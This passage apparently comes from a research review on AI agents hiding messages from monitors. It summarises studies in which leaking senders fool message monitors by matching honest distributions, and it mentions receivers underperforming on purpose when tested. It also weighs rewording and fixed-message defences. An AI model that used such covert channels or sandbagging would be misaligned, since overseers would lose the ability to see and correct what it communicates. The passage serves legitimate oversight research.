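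The gap can also be zero when there is a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message will affect none of them, although adding a task can only reduce what a sender can hide. They also describe a message that becomes useful only when the receiver learns another fact, like the delivery note that reached the payer on Thursday, so a test run without that fact will show no gap. A receiver that suspects a test could also answer badly on purpose, making the text seem less useful than it is.

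### What a monitor can learn from the messages alone

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) examines a monitor that knows the exact distribution of an honest sender's messages but not which private record is behind each one. It shows that even when a sender's messages match that distribution perfectly, the monitor may be unable to tell how much information they leak.

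In the simplest example, each message names one of 16 destinations and contains an extra bit. The honest sender tosses a coin for that bit, while the leaking sender copies it from a private record in which zeros and ones are equally common. Both senders always name the right destination, and their messages have the same distribution. But the leaking sender reveals five bits about the record, one more than the honest sender.

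Pandey and colleagues then tested a small Qwen model that read invented incident reports and directed each one to the right team. Its instructions prohibited revealing certain administrative details, and one bit of those details was the secret. In 8,192 test rounds, an outside reader recovered the secret bit every time from a leaking version of the sender. The leaking version still sent 98.6 percent of the reports to the right team, compared with 98.9 percent for the honest version.

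They also built a second leaking sender, designed to send messages with the same distribution as an honest sender's. The reader recovered the bit from its messages 97.7 percent of the time. The table gives the monitors' AUROC scores, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Monitor | First leaking sender | Sender that keeps the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| General checks of structure, wording or surprise, one message | 0.49–0.50 | 0.49–0.50 |
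| Likelihood test that knows how the first sender works, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| The same test, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Knows the code and the true secret bits, 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A single message from the first sender is weak evidence, but 16 together are strong evidence, at least for a monitor that knows what to look for. Still, at the threshold the researchers set in advance, the test caught only 56 percent of this sender's groups of 16 and falsely flagged 1.6 percent of honest groups. There were only 64 groups of each kind, so these percentages are rough.

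Pandey and colleagues prove that, when the secret bit is balanced, the signal (the change in the first sender's messages) is proportional to how much honest messages already reveal about the bit. Despite its instructions, the honest model mentioned at least one administrative detail in 18.8 percent of its messages. If it had mentioned these details less often, the leak would have been harder to detect.

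The likelihood test used the sender's weights to calculate each message's probability under each of the 64 possible records, much as an overseer would average over possible prompts when the real one is unknown. It did barely better than guessing against the second sender. The monitor in the last row succeeded because it also had the true secret bit behind each message, which an overseer would find in a complete record of the sender's context. But if the sender and receiver share a new random key bit for every message, even a monitor with the full records can find nothing, which is consistent with the auditing theorem of Vaikuntanathan and Zamir.

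### Rewording messages

The overseer can also try to remove hidden content without finding or reading it, by having a trusted model reword every message before it reaches the payer. If the trusted model picks one of the four wordings at random, the wording the payer receives contains no information about the verdict. The payer may still try to decode it and hold a good payment because the new wording happens to stand for "suspected fraud", so the overseer may need to tell the payer that the wording means nothing.

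Real rewriters are less thorough. Anwar and colleagues trained models to encode an applicant's nationality in loan summaries, using six different codes, and to make the loan decision from the summary. In the invented data, the correct decision depended on nationality, so a reader who knew the code was always right, while a reader with only the financial facts could be right about 70 percent of the time. A light rewriter kept the structure and all the details, and a heavy one was told to disrupt every possible code while preserving the meaning.

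| Where the code was | Correct after light rewording | Correct after heavy rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting (two codes) | 96% and 100% | 61% and 74% |
| Choice of words or grammar (two codes) | 50% and 84% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning (two codes) | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

The light rewriter fully removed only one of the six codes. The heavy rewriter disrupted all four codes in the formatting and language, but a model that compared the summaries found that it damaged the content of 16 percent of them, compared with 3 percent for the light rewriter. In one case, the heavy rewriter changed $18,742 in annual expenses to monthly expenses of the same amount.

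The errors also favoured the applicants. Heavy rewording of summaries without any code raised the share of correct approvals from 71 to 74 percent and lowered the share of correct rejections from 67 to 59 percent, because vaguer language removed signs of financial trouble. An accounts department would have the same problem if a rewriter blurred an amount or a due date.

Neither rewriter did much to disrupt codes carried by the meaning of the text, since a rewriter that preserves the meaning also preserves those codes. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, also found that messages carried by meaning can survive rewording. In their tests, a rewriter that was told which feature of the reasoning to remove reduced message recovery by 58 to 72 percentage points on one set of questions, but did not eliminate it.

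A rewriter can also learn to expose a code instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reword the coin-flip reasoning, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalising it for changing the receiver's answer. The gap almost disappeared because the outside reader gained much more from the new text, while the receiver gained about as much as before. This training requires an outside reader, a receiver that knows the code and a task with known answers, so an overseer could not use it on a code that depends on a missing document.

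The strictest form of rewording replaces free text with a few fixed messages. Pandey and colleagues replaced each incident message with the destination it named, or with a rejection if it named none. Every routing decision stayed the same, but an outside reader's success at recovering the secret bit fell from 100 percent to 49.95 percent. When the model chose the right destination, the fixed message depended only on the incident, so only routing errors could carry information about the secret. Errors occurred in 1.4 percent of rounds, so the messages could reveal at most 0.028 bits about a balanced secret bit. This bound holds even if the sender and receiver share a key.

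In the accounts department, the software could replace all four wordings with "Invoice 1182: check complete." The payer would still get the information it needs, but the wording could no longer encode a verdict. If the job required K different fixed messages, the choice among them could convey at most log₂K bits, or two bits for four messages. The software would also have to control the timing and order of the reviewer's messages, because these could still vary with the verdict. It should save the original messages for the overseer, who may find the key later, and deny the payer access to them.

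Fixed messages don't work when the payer needs a free-text explanation of, say, why a supplier disputes an amount. The overseer then has to choose between a light rewriter, which leaves more codes intact, and a heavy one, which introduces more errors. Giving the payer the amounts, dates and invoice numbers directly from the company's records would reduce the harm from those errors.
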